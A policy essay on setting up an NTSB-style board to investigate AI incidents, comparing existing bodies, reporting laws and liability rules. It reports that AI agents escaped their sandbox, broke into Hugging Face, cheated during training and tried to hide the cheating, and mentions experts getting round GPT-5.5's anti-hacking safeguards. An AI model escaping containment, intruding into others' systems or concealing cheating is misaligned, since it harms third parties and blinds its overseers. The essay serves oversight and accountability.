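The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. Within six hours, its experts found a way round the model's safeguards against helping hackers. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said they now worked, but according to Transformer the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI had no duty to wait for a proper test, and the institute had no power to require one. Anthropic later declined to give the institute its latest model.

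The American centre has a political problem too. That same month, Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's new director. The department changed its mind while he was preparing to start, and reportedly chose a former government science official instead. It may have had sound reasons, since having worked for two leading developers is a conflict of interest for someone who will evaluate them, though most of the expertise comes from such companies.

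Neither institute was designed to reconstruct failures, so judging them as investigation boards would be unfair. They could supply a board with experts, much as universities and laboratories would under RAND's proposal for the NTSB, but not when the failure happened in their own tests.

### What the law requires now

Many incidents never reach an investigator because nobody has to report them. California has the most relevant American law. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They don't have to tell the public. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the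 attack on Hugging Face.

That conclusion is plausible but less certain than it looked in July. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts evaluations designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, and METR reported in August that agents had tried to hide their cheating. A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply and that the attempts to hide cheating were reportable, though she would still have to show the higher risk of catastrophe.

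Even a report to the state would not have led to an investigation, because the law doesn't give the emergency office the power to conduct one. California's attorney general can sue, as he did in November. But the state has to prove its claims, and it has no duty to explain how the model learned to cheat if that would not help the state's case.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. Article 73 separately requires reports to national authorities about high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, the Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, through the developer's interfaces or other technical means, and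 can fine a developer that refuses.

This is the legal access that METR lacks, but the Commission is the regulator that enforces the Act, not an investigation board. After a failure, its experts would be working for the same body that had supervised the developer. The article also provides for evaluating a model rather than reconstructing an incident. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, and the Hugging Face case mostly involved an internal model, so it is unclear how much of that case the Commission could have examined.

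The table compares the powers and protections of these public bodies.

| Body | Can compel evidence | Enforces rules on the industry | Who can dismiss its leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB | Yes, by subpoena | No | The president |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, until 2025 | No | No | The Department of Homeland Security |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | The British government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | The Commerce Department |
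| European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes | The European Parliament |

### Proposals for an AI board

After METR's August report, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Under their proposal, summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), the body would be able to compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. In return, developers would get some protection. An investigation would open only after a clear trigger and cover only that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would lead so that companies didn't face several inquiries at once.

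If the law required a death or a large financial loss to trigger the board's involvement, it would miss most of the incidents of 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that had disclosed serious failures to contain their agents by late August. A better trigger would be an agent entering someone else's system without permission or getting out of its test environment, regardless of whether anyone was hurt or the agent was being tested. The board could then choose which cases deserved a full investigation.

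An AI board whose scope is "bound to the incident" should be able to trace the causes of that incident as far back as the evidence goes. If the phrase covered only the days of the attack, the board could not examine the training that taught the agents to cheat, which METR's terms also excluded. Aviation investigators routinely look at events years before a crash, such as how an airline trained its pilots.

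States might act first. Fox-Sowell reports, in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, that a framework from the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, would set out processes for states to follow when AI produces dangerous results. State investigations could produce the duplication that Arnold and Llerena want to avoid. But *Slaughter* is about the president's power over federal officials, so a state could still give its investigators fixed terms and protect them from dismissal, if its own constitution allowed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a Californian board could easily serve them with subpoenas.

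Congress has so far mostly asked questions, as it did at the September 30 Senate hearing where METR's president testified. Its committees can issue subpoenas, but their members belong to parties that have positions on AI. The main federal bill on outside checks, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on private verifiers and wouldn't create an investigation board.

### Objections to a board

The most practical objection is that the government can't hire the experts. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and leading AI companies pay researchers far more. Congress could exempt the board from the limit, as it has done for some financial regulators. The board could also keep a small permanent staff and borrow experts for each case. Three outsiders reconstructed most of the Hugging Face attack in a few weeks, so a board with 20 good investigators would be useful, as long as it chose its cases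 carefully and didn't have to take every complaint about a chatbot.

Borrowed experts bring a risk of capture, and the NTSB's own membership shows how hard this is to avoid. Funk reports that the Senate had recently confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, as a member. He presumably knows a lot about airlines, but he should not vote on a crash involving his former employer. A similar rule for an AI board would have to cover shares and job offers as well as past employment, and the board would need enough members to decide cases without those who are recused.

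The NTSB's rules for handling very sensitive evidence would suit AI quite well. They offer a response to developers, who will object that a board could leak their secrets. The NTSB cannot publish cockpit recordings, but it publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. If it wants to disclose a trade secret to protect public safety, the company can comment first, and the board then decides. OpenAI, by contrast, decided how many quotations from its agents' reasoning METR could print. Investigators could read the most dangerous material, such as working attack methods, on the developer's premises, so that the board doesn't become a target for hackers.

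Speed is a more serious difficulty. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash. In that time, a developer may have replaced a model several times, and a finding about the old one may no longer be much use. But the board published basic facts about the crash after two months, and it can issue urgent recommendations at any time. An AI board could publish a factual report within 60 days and take longer to investigate the causes. Findings about how training rewards cheating might stay relevant for years, because developers reuse their training methods.

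A board's investigation could also conflict with a criminal one. If the attorney general decides that a transport accident may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB has to let the FBI lead the investigation. Breaking into Hugging Face would clearly have been a crime if a person had done it on purpose, but nobody knows whether an AI agent can have criminal intent. A law that copied the NTSB's rule without settling that question could give the most important AI investigations to the FBI, which would be looking for someone to prosecute.

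### Candour and liability

Investigators want people to admit mistakes that courts may punish, but people who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer information. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems succeed both in getting people to report mistakes and in holding them accountable.

Aviation encourages candid reporting partly by keeping the reports separate from the regulator. The FAA set up a confidential system for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Wei and Heim call this system the gold standard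 for voluntary reporting. AI engineers could use a similar system to report problems before they cause harm, such as an agent that has started leaving messages for other agents.

The conflict is harder to avoid after a serious failure. Arizona prosecuted the operator of the Uber car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. People in the operator's position have a reason to be less candid with investigators, and a rule that covers only civil lawsuits doesn't protect them from prosecution.

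It may not help companies much either. Suppose a developer faces a $300 million lawsuit, and that proof that its staff ignored a warning would raise its chance of losing by 20 percentage points. The proof would therefore cost it $60 million on average. Suppose the other side has a 50% chance of finding the proof without any help. The cost of admitting the fact to investigators then depends on the rule:

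- If the court can use the admission, the other side is certain to have the proof instead of having a 50% chance. The admission costs the developer 0.5 × $60 million = $30 million.
- If the court can't use the admission but the board publishes it, the other side knows where to look. If this raises its chance of finding separate proof to 90%, the admission costs 0.4 × $60 million = $24 million.
- If the board keeps the admission secret, it costs nothing, but the public doesn't learn that the staff ignored a warning.

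In this example, the American legal rule on NTSB reports removes only a fifth of the company's reason to stay silent. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever a published report makes the evidence much easier to find. So the board probably has to get its evidence mainly from subpoenas, records and penalties for lying. In the Uber case, the streaming records were more reliable than the operator's memory.

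Protection makes more sense for individual employees than for companies. An engineer who misjudged an alert has much more to fear from an honest interview than her employer does, and the logs may not show what she was thinking. A law could leave companies liable but stop them from dismissing staff for talking to the board, and stop plaintiffs and prosecutors from using employees' statements against them personally, unless the employees had lied or caused harm on purpose.

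The rule also matters to victims, because if courts couldn't use any of the board's findings, a small company harmed by an AI agent would have to repeat an investigation it couldn't afford. The judge in the litigation over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill excluded all the investigation reports, but the parties there had enormous legal budgets. For AI, it would probably be fairest to let courts use the transcripts and the factual report, but not the board's opinion on the cause. A judge could then hear both sides on who should pay, without treating an opinion meant to prevent future failures as a ruling on liability.

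Lawmakers should also check which lawsuits the exclusion covers. The NTSB's rule mentions only civil actions for damages. California wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take away profits, remedies that may not count as damages. If Congress copied the wording for AI, a state could still try to use the board's conclusions against a developer, so the developer's lawyers might advise staff to be very careful with investigators.
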